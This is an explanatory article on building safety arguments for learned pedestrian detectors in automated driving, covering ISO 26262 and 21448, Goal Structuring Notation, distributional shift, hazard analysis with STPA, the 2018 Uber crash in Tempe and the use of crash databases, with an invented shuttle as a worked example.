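# Evidence for the safety of learned driving components when the task is underspecified and conditions change

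## What a safety argument for a learned driving component must show

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human watching the road. It uses data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and other sources to model its surroundings, then plans a path and controls the steering, motor and brakes. Developers write some parts as ordinary software. Other parts, especially those that recognise objects in camera images, are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. A typical one is a neural network that receives a video frame and returns a box around each pedestrian, with a confidence score for each box.

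Engineers train such components because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, since people crouch, carry umbrellas, push bicycles and disappear halfway behind parked vans. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) cites an appendix to the international standard ISO 21448 for the point that developers mainly use machine learning where the problem cannot be fully specified. This creates a difficulty for safety engineers, who ordinarily check software against its specification. Even a detector that passes every available test will later encounter streets, weather and people that its training data did not contain.

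A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured set of claims, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. "Acceptably" means that some risk remains and that the developers can justify how much. Engineers write safety cases for internal reviewers and outside assessors. If a company has no safety case, Gauerhof notes, its ordinary development records are used instead in legal proceedings.

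### The stated environment and the four standards

The environment in the definition is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developers intend the system to drive. A narrower domain requires a smaller safety claim. If the developers exclude snow, they do not have to show that the detector works in snow, but they must show that the vehicle does not drive in it.

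No description of the domain can be complete. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) use a single intersection as an example. To plan a path through it, an engineer describes lanes, signs, traffic lights and other road users. To evaluate a camera component, the engineer must also describe illumination, weather, colours and textures, and at the level of individual pixels the combinations are practically infinite. The written description therefore stays coarse, and developers rely on recordings from many real situations to capture the detail it omits.

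A vehicle can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming that causes unsafe behaviour in a fault-free system, and a triggering condition is the circumstance in the world that turns the shortcoming into hazardous behaviour. In one case that Abrecht and colleagues describe, a vehicle drives past a new kind of road sign that orders it to stop, because the network never saw a similar sign in training and does not recognise it. Whether an error matters depends on the rest of the system and on the situation. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also orders a stop, its output is still wrong but no hazard results.

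Four standards address different parts of this problem. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards from functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the camera and computer both work correctly but the system still fails to detect a pedestrian, the hazard falls mainly under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and connects the safety properties of learned components to these two older standards. It was still a draft when Gauerhof wrote, and ISO published it in 2024. UL 4600 covers automated vehicles that must drive safely without human interaction, and it makes the safety case the developer's most important document.

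### An invented shuttle

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers around a city centre at up to 40 km/h. A neural network is used to detect pedestrians in its camera images, and lidar and radar cover the same stretch of road as a back-up. An encounter is one approach to a person whom the shuttle could hit. A miss is an encounter in which the camera detector fails to detect the person by the required distance. The definition includes a distance because the shuttle covers about 11 metres per second at top speed, so a detection one second late may be useless.

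The developers set a target that the camera detector miss no more than 0.1% of encounters. This figure is illustrative. No standard or regulator prescribes it, and a real team would have to derive its own.

One miss in a thousand would be far too high a collision rate, so the camera's target is tolerable only because the car has other sensors. Over a million encounters, the target permits the camera to miss 1,000 people. If lidar and radar also failed in 1% of those cases, ten people would go undetected. If they failed in 20%, perhaps because the heavy rain that blinds the camera also weakens the lidar, the number would be 200. The target depends on an assumption about how often the sensors fail together, and the safety argument must state that assumption explicitly so that an assessor can challenge it.

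### Writing the argument down

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six basic elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that leads from supporting goals to the goal above them. A solution refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report. A context fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms. An assumption is a statement that the engineers deliberately leave unsupported, and a justification gives their reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy.

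Arrows connect the elements and may not form loops, so that no claim supports itself. An assumption attached to a goal applies to everything beneath that goal, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

Written out in words, a small argument for the invented shuttle could run as follows:

- Goal 1: while the shuttle drives at normal speed, its camera detector misses at most 0.1% of encounters.
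- Context: the mapped streets of one city centre, speeds up to 40 km/h, no falling snow.
- Assumption: the camera is clean and correctly aligned.
- Strategy: treat the conditions that the developers have examined separately from all others.
- Goal 2, in support of goal 1: in the examined conditions, the detector misses at most 0.1% of encounters. Solution: the test report.
- Goal 3, in support of goal 1: in any other condition, the shuttle recognises the problem and leaves normal driving before it meets a pedestrian. Solution: the report on trials of its monitoring software.

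If goals 2 and 3 are true, goal 1 follows. Writing the argument out makes its weak point easy to find. Goal 3 covers any other condition, but the trials can only have included conditions that somebody thought of trying. The notation cannot close that gap, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument.

### Two kinds of underspecification

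Engineers and machine-learning researchers use "underspecification" to mean different things. A task is underspecified when the intended behaviour is more varied than the written requirements. The Bosch researchers Gauerhof, Munk and Burton take this idea from Koopman and Wagner's *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) in their 2018 paper on pedestrian detection, which is reprinted in Gauerhof's dissertation. The shuttle's requirements may refer to "pedestrians crossing the road", but its developers surely also intend it to stop for a wheelchair user, or for a road worker standing waist-deep in a manhole.

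A model is underspecified when many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. Suppose the shuttle's developers train the same network twice, from different random starting values, and both copies miss 0.1% of the encounters in the test set. One copy may rely on the outline of the body and the other on the contrast between dark trousers and pale paving. The two copies agree on a dry day, but the second fails on wet black asphalt, and nothing in the test report distinguished it from the first. Experiments with retrained copies of one network have found such differences.

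More careful requirements help with an underspecified task but do little for an underspecified model. Even a perfect description of pedestrians would not determine which of the many well-scoring networks training produces.

Both weaknesses come to the surface under distributional shift, a difference between the conditions represented in the data and those the system meets in operation. Statisticians describe the data by a joint probability p(x, y), where x is the input, here an image, and y the correct answer, here the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The joint probability factors in two ways, as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y), and the usual names for the kinds of shift say which factor has moved:

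- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. Low winter sun produces images that the summer recordings lack, but a person in such an image is still a person.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. On market day many more images contain pedestrians, who look as they always did.
- Concept shift: p(y|x) changes. The developers decide that riders on electric scooters should form a class of their own, and an image that last year counted as "pedestrian" now has a different correct answer.

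The type of change determines what evidence engineers need. If the only change is in how often things occur, and the old data contain enough examples of everything that now occurs, engineers can reweight their old test results. They need new recordings if new kinds of images appear, and new labels if a concept has changed.

Abrecht and colleagues instead sort shifts by their source. The world may change after developers finish collecting data, or the data may never have matched the intended domain. Their example of a changing world is the electric scooter. Many datasets contain none, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally report the rider as a pedestrian. The sensor can also age, which gradually changes the images even if the street stays the same.

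### The 2018 argument for a pedestrian detector

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton wrote their safety argument for a convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used on images, that detects pedestrians in a vehicle's video. They address two hazards: the vehicle brakes or swerves hard for no reason, or it brakes too late or not at all. They argue that driving a set distance safely isn't enough to show that the network is safe, because the route may not have included all the conditions that matter. They therefore use test drives only to supplement a structured specification.

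That specification begins with requirements on the detector. It must find pedestrians above a set height and width in pixels, even when a set percentage of the body is hidden. It must stay below set limits on false alarms and missed detections per 1,000 frames, and its boxes must be within a set number of pixels of the true position. Its confidence score must reflect how uncertain the classification is. The specification uses letters in place of all these numbers because the values depend on the vehicle's speed, its braking distance and the rest of the system.

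Counting misses per frame doesn't show how often a detector misses a person for the whole approach. Suppose the shuttle's camera takes 30 frames a second and an approach lasts three seconds, or 90 frames. A detector that misses 1% of frames, scattered at random, still finds practically every person in time. Another that detects nothing during 1% of approaches and is otherwise perfect has the same per-frame miss rate, but it misses 1% of encounters, ten times the shuttle's target.

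The top goal of the argument is that the learned function meets its intended functionality. The strategy is to show that development has sufficiently reduced the root causes of functional insufficiencies. The argument has a separate goal for each of three such causes.

The first goal is to reduce the risk from underspecification of the task. Three sub-goals support it:

- The developers know the environment well enough. The main evidence is a hazard analysis and risk assessment, the procedure in ISO 26262 by which engineers identify dangerous events and rate them. The authors want engineers to extend it to properties of the environment that make a situation critical, such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces. They also ask for an explicit exclusion of unintended uses, and for explicit assumptions about the environment that engineers can later check by review, analysis and monitoring. The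 numbered list of evidence near the end of the paper adds an accident database, which fits most naturally here.
- The developers know the task well enough. The evidence is a requirements specification that includes attributes specific to the task. For instance, neither the colour of a person's clothes nor their position in the image should affect whether the detector finds them.
- The function's sensitivity to unpredictable or unspecified influences is low enough. Here the authors ask for an investigation of how the function responds to environmental changes, a review of distributional shift over time and between places, and a review of whether the invariance requirements suit the intended function. Run-time monitoring of the assumptions, validation in the field and statistical extrapolation from the collected data complete the list.

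A safety argument must show that the developers know the environment and the task. It must also show that the trained network itself has low sensitivity, because the developers' knowledge will be incomplete.

The second goal is to reduce the risk from the semantic gap, which in the 2018 paper concerns reliance on implicit knowledge, and in particular unsupported claims that the training, test and validation data are relevant to the real task. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), an analysis from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses the same term for the distance between what people intend and what they specify, which is almost what the 2018 paper means by underspecification. The 2018 paper's sub-goals are that the developers describe the classes of pedestrian accurately, that they describe the required accuracy of location well, and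 that the described environment differs little from the real one. The evidence consists largely of dataset specifications, together with checks on variations in people's appearance, size and location and on how closely the specified validation data resemble reality. The data need not reproduce how often situations occur, but the developers must include enough critical situations even if they are rare.

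The third goal is to reduce the risk from the deductive gap, which arises when engineers carry invalid assumptions from one level of the design to another. In a learned component this can mean that the network has picked up the wrong features. Nine sub-goals support the claim. They concern

- the dataset, which must suffice for the intended function;
- the fit of the model, which should neither memorise its training data nor learn too little from them;
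- the trained network, whose main influences the developers must understand, whose robustness must suffice, and whose learned features must suit the task;
- later changes, including new parameters, differences between the computer used for training and the one in the vehicle, and changes to the latter.

The evidence includes statistical evaluation, tests with faulty and deliberately manipulated inputs, uncertainty estimates, and images that highlight which parts of a picture drove a detection. The authors consider a formal proof of correctness unrealistic here because nobody can describe all possible street images mathematically, as a proof requires.

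### How far the argument carries

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton did not evaluate their argument because, they say, any evaluation would depend on the particular environment, task and system. They offer a structure for the argument but no test results. They note that an author should justify why three goals suffice to support the top one, but they do not do so themselves, and nothing in the paper rules out a further root cause. The branch on the deductive gap also assumes, without justification, that the developers already understand and have described the intended function. That assumption fails if either of the other two goals fails.

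They justify only one choice, the type of network. They argue that convolutional networks win image-classification contests and assume that contest performance indicates potential for classification in general. This supports the choice of network but provides little evidence of safety. In the introduction to her dissertation, Gauerhof herself calls benchmark comparison inappropriate for a safety argument, because the best available method may still not be good enough.

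Following earlier work on confidence in safety arguments, the Fraunhofer analysis, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, sorts such doubts into those about context (whether the stated domain is the real one), evidence (whether the test report is sound and relevant) and inference (whether the supporting claims establish the claim above them). The missing justification for the three goals is a doubt about inference, so further testing would not remove it. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them.

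The claims in the table come from the 2018 argument, which does not list the doubts beside them.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it supports | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The developers know the environment | A condition enters the analysis only if someone thinks of it |
| Accident database | The developers know the environment | Crashes of human drivers reveal little about conditions that confuse only a neural network |
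| Exclusion of unintended uses | The developers know the environment | People may use the vehicle that way regardless |
| Explicit assumptions | The developers know the environment | An assumption may become false after release |
| Written requirements | The developers know the task | The intention may still be more varied than the text |
| Invariance requirements | The developers know the task; sensitivity is low | A supposedly irrelevant change may matter, and nobody can list all the irrelevant ones |
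| Test results | The trained network is robust enough | Networks with equal scores may behave differently outside the test conditions |
| Review of distributional shift | Sensitivity is low | The shift may lie in an attribute that nobody recorded |
| Run-time monitoring | Sensitivity is low; the assumptions still hold | The monitor may overlook the same situation as the detector, or react too late |
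| Field validation and extrapolation | Sensitivity is low | The rarest dangerous events may be missing from the sample |

How much of each kind of evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement. In 2018, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton found that the industry had not agreed on what weight of evidence is sufficient or when a team may stop testing. Five years later, the Fraunhofer analysis still found no consensus on which methods suffice.

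The items in the table also do not fail independently. The 2018 paper gives the example of firefighters. If the specification does not mention them, the dataset may contain none, and the trained network may then fail to recognise one in the street. A test set built from the same specification would not contain any either, so testing would not reveal the failure.

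## Analyse the hazards and turn them into requirements

Hazard analysis gives engineers an early chance to notice an omission such as the forgotten firefighters, because they ask how the vehicle could hurt someone before they decide what the detector must do.

Engineers commonly combine three procedures. The hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262 starts from ways the vehicle could behave wrongly. The search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448 starts from circumstances in the world. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands that one part of a system sends to another. When engineers apply all three to the danger that the invented shuttle brakes too late for a pedestrian, they get quite different lists.

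### Rate the hazardous events

The engineers take one function of the vehicle, here "brake for people in the shuttle's path", and run through guide words such as "no", "late", "too little" and "unintended". Each guide word suggests a wrong behaviour. The same behaviour may be harmless on an empty street and deadly at a school gate, so the engineers pair it with an operational situation. ISO 26262 calls the pair a hazardous event. They then rate each event on three scales:

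- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (a situation that arises on almost every drive).
- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% of the drivers or other people involved could avoid it).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously the company must develop the parts involved. The levels run from A to D, the most demanding. Below A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. When none of the three ratings is zero, their sum gives the same result as the table: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything less means QM.

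For the invented shuttle, with invented ratings, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Behaviour | Situation | Ratings | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late or not at all | A person crosses ahead at 40 km/h | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Brakes hard for no reason | Passengers are standing and a car follows closely | S2, E4, C2 | B |
| Releases the brake too soon | A person is still crossing and the shuttle is nearly at a standstill | S2, E3, C3 | B |

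Nobody on board can take over the shuttle's brakes, and a pedestrian who trusts it to stop may not jump aside, so the team rates controllability C3 in the first row. The exposure rating is more open to wishful thinking. A team that believes people cross almost only at marked crossings might give people crossing elsewhere an exposure rating of E2, and no step in the procedure tests that belief. The E2 rating lowers the sum from 10 to 8 and the level from D to B.

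Engineers also cannot derive a tolerable miss rate for a neural network from an ASIL, which determines the measures required against malfunctions. ISO 21448 reuses the severity and controllability ratings for hazards in a fault-free system but assigns no ASIL to them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, warn that the likelihood of machine-learning failures is hard to quantify. They suggest that engineers assume the worst case where necessary and gain experience through a limited first deployment.

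### Search for triggering conditions

The ratings do not explain why the shuttle would brake late while every part works as built. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) traces the path to harm. Glare exposes a weakness in the detector, which then misses an object. The software that follows objects from frame to frame can make up for the missed detection, and very likely will if the glare lasts a single frame. If it does not, the hazard occurs: the vehicle fails to start braking in time. This leads to harm only if someone is close enough to be hit.

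Engineers therefore have to look for both conditions that make the detector fail and situations in which a failure would hurt someone. They would find no danger by searching thoroughly for glare on a street without pedestrians, or by listing busy crossings where the light is always good.

The shuttle's engineers could list what varies in their city centre (sun angle, wet paving, clothing, what people carry, what hides them) and ask how each variation might make a person hard to detect. Suppose one street runs due east. On clear mornings around the equinox, the sun is just above the far end of the street, and anyone crossing there appears as a dark shape in an overexposed image. An umbrella hides a person's head and shoulders. When two people carry a mattress, the camera may see only their legs. The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 might have missed these cases, and would otherwise have recorded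 them all as "brakes late".

Engineers learn of some conditions only through a crash. Gauerhof describes a fatal crash in which a perception function in Tesla's Autopilot misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, adding a safeguard or narrowing the domain. They must first find the unknown ones, and can only guess how many there are.

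### Trace unsafe commands

Engineers can use STPA to find trouble that arises after a correct detection, which a list of difficult images won't reveal. It has four steps. First, they name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the states that could lead to them, such as a shuttle being closer to a person than its stopping distance. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram showing which parts command others and what feedback the commanding parts receive. Third, they identify when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for scenarios that could produce those unsafe commands, including wrong or late feedback.

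In the shuttle, a planner commands the brakes. It relies on a tracker, which links the detector's boxes from frame to frame into moving objects. STPA distinguishes four ways in which the brake command can be unsafe, and each leads to a scenario:

- The command is missing. The tracker has merged a child with the parked car behind her, so the planner treats both as stationary.
- The planner gives the command when it should not. A man has stepped back on to the pavement, but the tracker still extends his old path into the road, and the car behind runs into the shuttle.
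- The command comes too late. The tracker waits for ten matching frames before it reports a new object. At 30 frames a second and top speed, the shuttle travels 3.7 m in that time.
- The command ends too soon. A woman passes behind a lamp post, the tracker deletes her, and the planner releases the brake.

The detector may work perfectly in all four, so a search for triggering conditions in the camera image would probably miss them. The same questions apply to the speed command. Driving at 40 km/h beside a row of parked vans is unsafe however good the detector is, because a child can step out ten metres ahead.

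STPA also misses some hazards. The diagram shows the detector as a single box, so it doesn't reveal that dark trousers on wet asphalt confuse this particular network. People outside the vehicle are also hard to represent. Bloomfield and colleagues note that others may behave differently once they know that a system is autonomous. If the townspeople learn that the shuttle always stops, more of them may walk out in front of it, and the exposure ratings will be out of date.

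### From late braking to 48 pixels

The safety goal is the hazard turned round: the shuttle must stop before it reaches a person in its path. To derive a requirement for the detector, the engineers need a distance. A vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a stops within

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the shuttle travels 5.6 m before the brakes act and 12.3 m while braking, for a total of about 18 m. The engineers add 7 m for the tracker's delay and for errors in the measured distance, so they require detection at 25 m. At top speed, the shuttle covers the extra 7 m in 0.63 s, or 19 frames.

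An object of height H at distance Z is fH/Z pixels high in the image, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a 1 m tall child 25 m away is 1,200 × 1/25 = 48 pixels high. The requirement could then read: "The detector shall report any person whose image is at least 48 pixels high by the time the shuttle is 25 m away, and shall miss no more than 0.1% of such encounters."

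The sentence excludes some people who are partly hidden. A road worker standing waist-deep in a manhole may show only 80 cm above the ground, which spans 38 pixels. If a car bonnet hides the lower half of the child, 24 pixels remain. A team that tests only people of at least 48 pixels will never learn how the detector treats either one. The engineers must lower the limit or write further requirements for partly hidden people.

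The 25 m detection distance is also based on a deceleration of 5 m/s². On wet leaves the deceleration may fall to 3 m/s², and the shuttle would then need 26 m to stop. The safety argument must either state the 5 m/s² as an assumption that the shuttle can check, or support it with brake tests on the worst surface in the domain.

No requirement on the detector helps when a child steps out from between two vans 10 m ahead. The equation gives a stopping distance of 10 m at 7.8 m/s, or 28 km/h, so the engineers write a speed limit into the planner for places where parked vehicles hide the pavement. They then set the detector's target using only approaches in which the person is visible at 25 m, and rely on the speed limit for the others.

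In ordinary software, an assessor could trace such a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that engineers of a learned component can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but usually not to the part of the network that meets it. The component may pass individual test cases, but that does not show that the requirement holds in general. Gauerhof proposes explicit links between hazards, requirements, data and results to partly make up for this. With these links, the shuttle's engineers could at least check whether their recordings contain any small children at 25 m.

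### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's recordings.

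The software classified objects as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could use only their measured movement to predict that they would cross, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the positions recorded before the change.

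Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it repeatedly changed her class between vehicle, other and bicycle, but never to pedestrian. After each change the software had no record of her earlier movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or cyclist would. With 1.5 seconds left she was partly in the vehicle's own lane, and the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

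According to the NTSB, full braking could have stopped the vehicle if it had begun about 2.1 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed the software to suppress hard braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the human operator could take over. After that second, the software began to slow the vehicle only gently, because the design did not allow hard braking to soften a collision it could not prevent. The vehicle struck the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

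The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an analysis confined to malfunctions would have missed the problem. The task was underspecified, because Uber surely intended its vehicles not to hit people who cross away from a crosswalk, yet the system's design did not assign such people the goal of crossing. The operational design domain for Tempe restricted speed, type of road, weather and road surface, but it did not exclude pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues hold that an automated driving system should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others, and they count failure to do so as a functional insufficiency. They concede that the line between such an insufficiency and a departure from the domain may be vague.

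Uber had enough information to list jaywalking pedestrians as a hazard. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB records in one place that operators met jaywalking pedestrians "routinely" and in another that they did so "occasionally", but either frequency would have justified listing the hazard. Uber also trained its operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. The local crash history would have been a poor substitute for this experience, because it listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in ten years.

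The crash had causes besides the missing goal. The investigators said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while her phone was streaming a television show, and they listed the company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Volvo's own emergency braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had disabled it to avoid possible radar interference. After the crash, Uber's engineers revised the software to include crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians, keep an object's history when its class changed, and stop suppressing braking. In the company's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Because the engineers changed several things at once, the simulation does not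 show how much the crossing goal contributed.

A careful STPA might have found the fatal sequence in advance, though this is easier to say in hindsight. In the last step of an STPA, analysts look for scenarios such as "the planner does not brake because each new label erases the object's movement".

### Why the list stays open, and what engineers can do about it

In the 2018 argument by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, hazard analysis supports the claim that the developers know the environment well enough. Bloomfield and colleagues break this kind of claim down further, requiring that qualified people used a suitable method and sound risk criteria, and that the result contains all relevant scenarios, credible causes and potential controls. As evidence they list minutes of review meetings, simulation results and incident reports. They concede that completeness is hard to demonstrate and ask engineers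 to show instead that they used all reasonable means. An assessor can use the minutes to check that competent people looked for hazards, but can learn little from them about whether those people missed any.

Triggering conditions are harder to find for learned components. Engineers judge which images are difficult by their own eyesight, but a network may fail on an image that any person would find easy. Retraining can also change which images cause failures, so a search for triggering conditions is partly out of date as soon as developers train a new version.

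One remedy is to have several teams work separately and compare their lists. The overlap between two lists gives an estimate of the total number of triggering conditions, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many fish marked in one catch reappear in a second. If one team finds 40 conditions for the shuttle, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. This calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that every condition is equally easy to find. If both teams learned from the same checklist, they will overlook the same conditions, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Teams that use different methods, such as STPA and a search for triggering conditions, are less likely to share omissions.

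Language models could serve as a cheap additional team, but the evidence for their competence is mixed. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 3,000 hazard cases that certified engineers had produced in industrial projects, all concerning one malfunction, unwanted drive force. Given the malfunction and a traffic situation, nine models had to describe the hazardous event, name the people at risk and assign the ISO 26262 ratings. The best macro-F1 score for the ASIL was 0.261. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common levels equally.

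With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models nearly always named the right people at risk. For agreement with the experts' chain of events, however, no model scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This casts some doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models produce plausible hazard descriptions and fail mainly at the ratings. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. The share of cases that the experts had rated A, B or C and the models rated QM, for which ordinary quality management would suffice, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

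The benchmark does not measure how many hazards a model can find, because each case supplies the malfunction. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closer by having language models from several vendors apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake. The models listed different numbers of losses but agreed on the substance. DeepSeek-V3 listed eight, from fatal collisions to warranty claims for worn brakes. The agreement could mean that little is missing. It could equally mean that the models learned from similar texts and omit the same things, in which case comparing their lists would wrongly suggest that they are complete. Measuring what share of the real hazards a person or a model finds would require a complete list, which nobody has for an open street.

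Engineers can also write down their assumptions so that others can check them. Anyone who has spent a day on the route can refute "Pedestrians enter the road only at crosswalks" if it is written down, but it may go unnoticed for 50,000 trips if it is only implicit in a path predictor's code. For the shuttle, the list would include the braking deceleration, the minimum height of a person and the belief that nobody lies in the road. When an assumption proves false, the developers must design for the condition or exclude it from the domain. Bloomfield and colleagues add that engineers should review the analysis before they move a system to a new environment, where different assumptions may fail.

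A team can agree in advance on when to stop looking for new triggering conditions, based on how often it still finds one. Suppose the shuttle's developers drive the route with a human ready to brake and collect 2,000 troubled encounters, in which the detector reported a person late or lost them for several frames. They assign each encounter to a triggering condition and find that six conditions occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next troubled encounter involves an unlisted condition is the number of conditions seen once divided by the number of observations, which here is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If one encounter in fifty is troubled, unlisted conditions will appear in about 6 of every 100,000 encounters, compared with the 100 misses that the target permits.

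The estimate holds only for driving like that in the sample. For example, 2,000 encounters recorded between May and August include no low November sun, so the team may find nothing new all August and then add several conditions to the list in the first week of November. The estimate also depends on how the team defines its categories, because someone who files every dark image under "poor light" will rarely report anything new.

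## Use accident databases to check the hazard analysis

The shuttle team's own driving covers one summer in one city, while crash records cover millions of vehicles over decades. Engineers can search these records for hazards they missed in their analysis, take severity and exposure figures from them, and use the crash rate of human drivers as a baseline for an automated fleet.

### What a crash record contains

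Teams from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) drive to injury crashes in and around Hanover and Dresden. They measure skid marks and damage, collect medical findings and later reconstruct each vehicle's path and speed. A single record may contain thousands of entries. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), runs a similar programme, the Crash Investigation Sampling System. Victor, Kusano and colleagues describe it in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* as a nationally representative database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow.

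NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System has more cases but less detail. It is a national sample of police reports, coded for crash type, lighting, injuries and other details. An engineer could use it to estimate how often cars hit pedestrians at night, but would need an in-depth record to learn when a particular driver braked.

Nearly all the drivers in these databases are human. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, sets two deadlines:

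- Within five days of learning of the crash, if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed a tow.
- By the 15th of the following month, if none of this happened but the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Companies must also report cheaper damage if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

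Since June 2025, a company no longer has to report a crash in which a car bumps its stationary automated vehicle and causes $500 of damage, so analysts cannot simply compare the number of reports before and after that date. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the reporting thresholds and announced that it plans to write the reporting order into regulation.

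Each report includes the vehicle's movement before the crash, the damage, the worst injury and the company's narrative. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the narrative, the software version, and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, all of which an outside safety engineer would particularly want.

### Look for missing crash types

NHTSA's pre-crash typology, published in 2007, sorts crashes into 37 scenarios by what the vehicles and people were doing just before, such as a car approaching a stopped vehicle or turning left across oncoming traffic. For each scenario, the shuttle's engineers can either name the matching event in their hazard analysis or write down why it cannot occur. The part of their analysis shown earlier covers only braking. When they reached the scenario of a vehicle backing up, they would ask whether the shuttle ever reverses,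 perhaps out of a street blocked by a delivery van, and whether any camera faces backward.

This check can find missing hazardous events but not missing triggering conditions. The scenario "a car hits a pedestrian" can include the person under an umbrella, the person against the low sun and the two people with a mattress. It also includes the Tempe crash, so Uber's engineers could have marked the scenario as covered without noticing that their software erased an object's history.

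Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use the typology to put a number on what a hazard list omits. In their safety argument, they limit the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by misperception. They divide this limit, γ_C, among the listed patterns of hazardous misperception and reserve a residual, γ_res, for everything unlisted:

γ_C ≥ γ_res + Σγ_i

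They state that the typology's scenarios account for 99.4% of all reported light-vehicle crashes, and suggest the remaining 0.6% as a basis for γ_res. They explicitly assume that data about human-caused crashes apply to automated driving and that only reported light-vehicle crashes count.

Even if both assumptions hold, 0.6% can't be used directly as a limit on γ_res, because it is a share of crashes and γ_res is a probability per moment of driving. If a moment is one camera frame, at 30 frames a second, a limit of 0.006 would allow an unlisted crash every 167 frames, or about every 5.6 seconds. To turn the share into a usable limit, engineers must multiply it by an overall crash rate. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, a human rate discussed below, 0.6% comes to one unlisted crash per 41 million miles. But engineers would need the automated vehicle's own crash rate, which is what they are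 trying to limit. Salay and colleagues call the 0.6% only a basis for the bound, so they may have had a conversion in mind, but they don't give one.

An automated system would also change the share of crashes that fall in unlisted scenarios. If it prevented nine tenths of the crashes in the listed scenarios and no others, unlisted scenarios would account for 5.7% of the remaining crashes.

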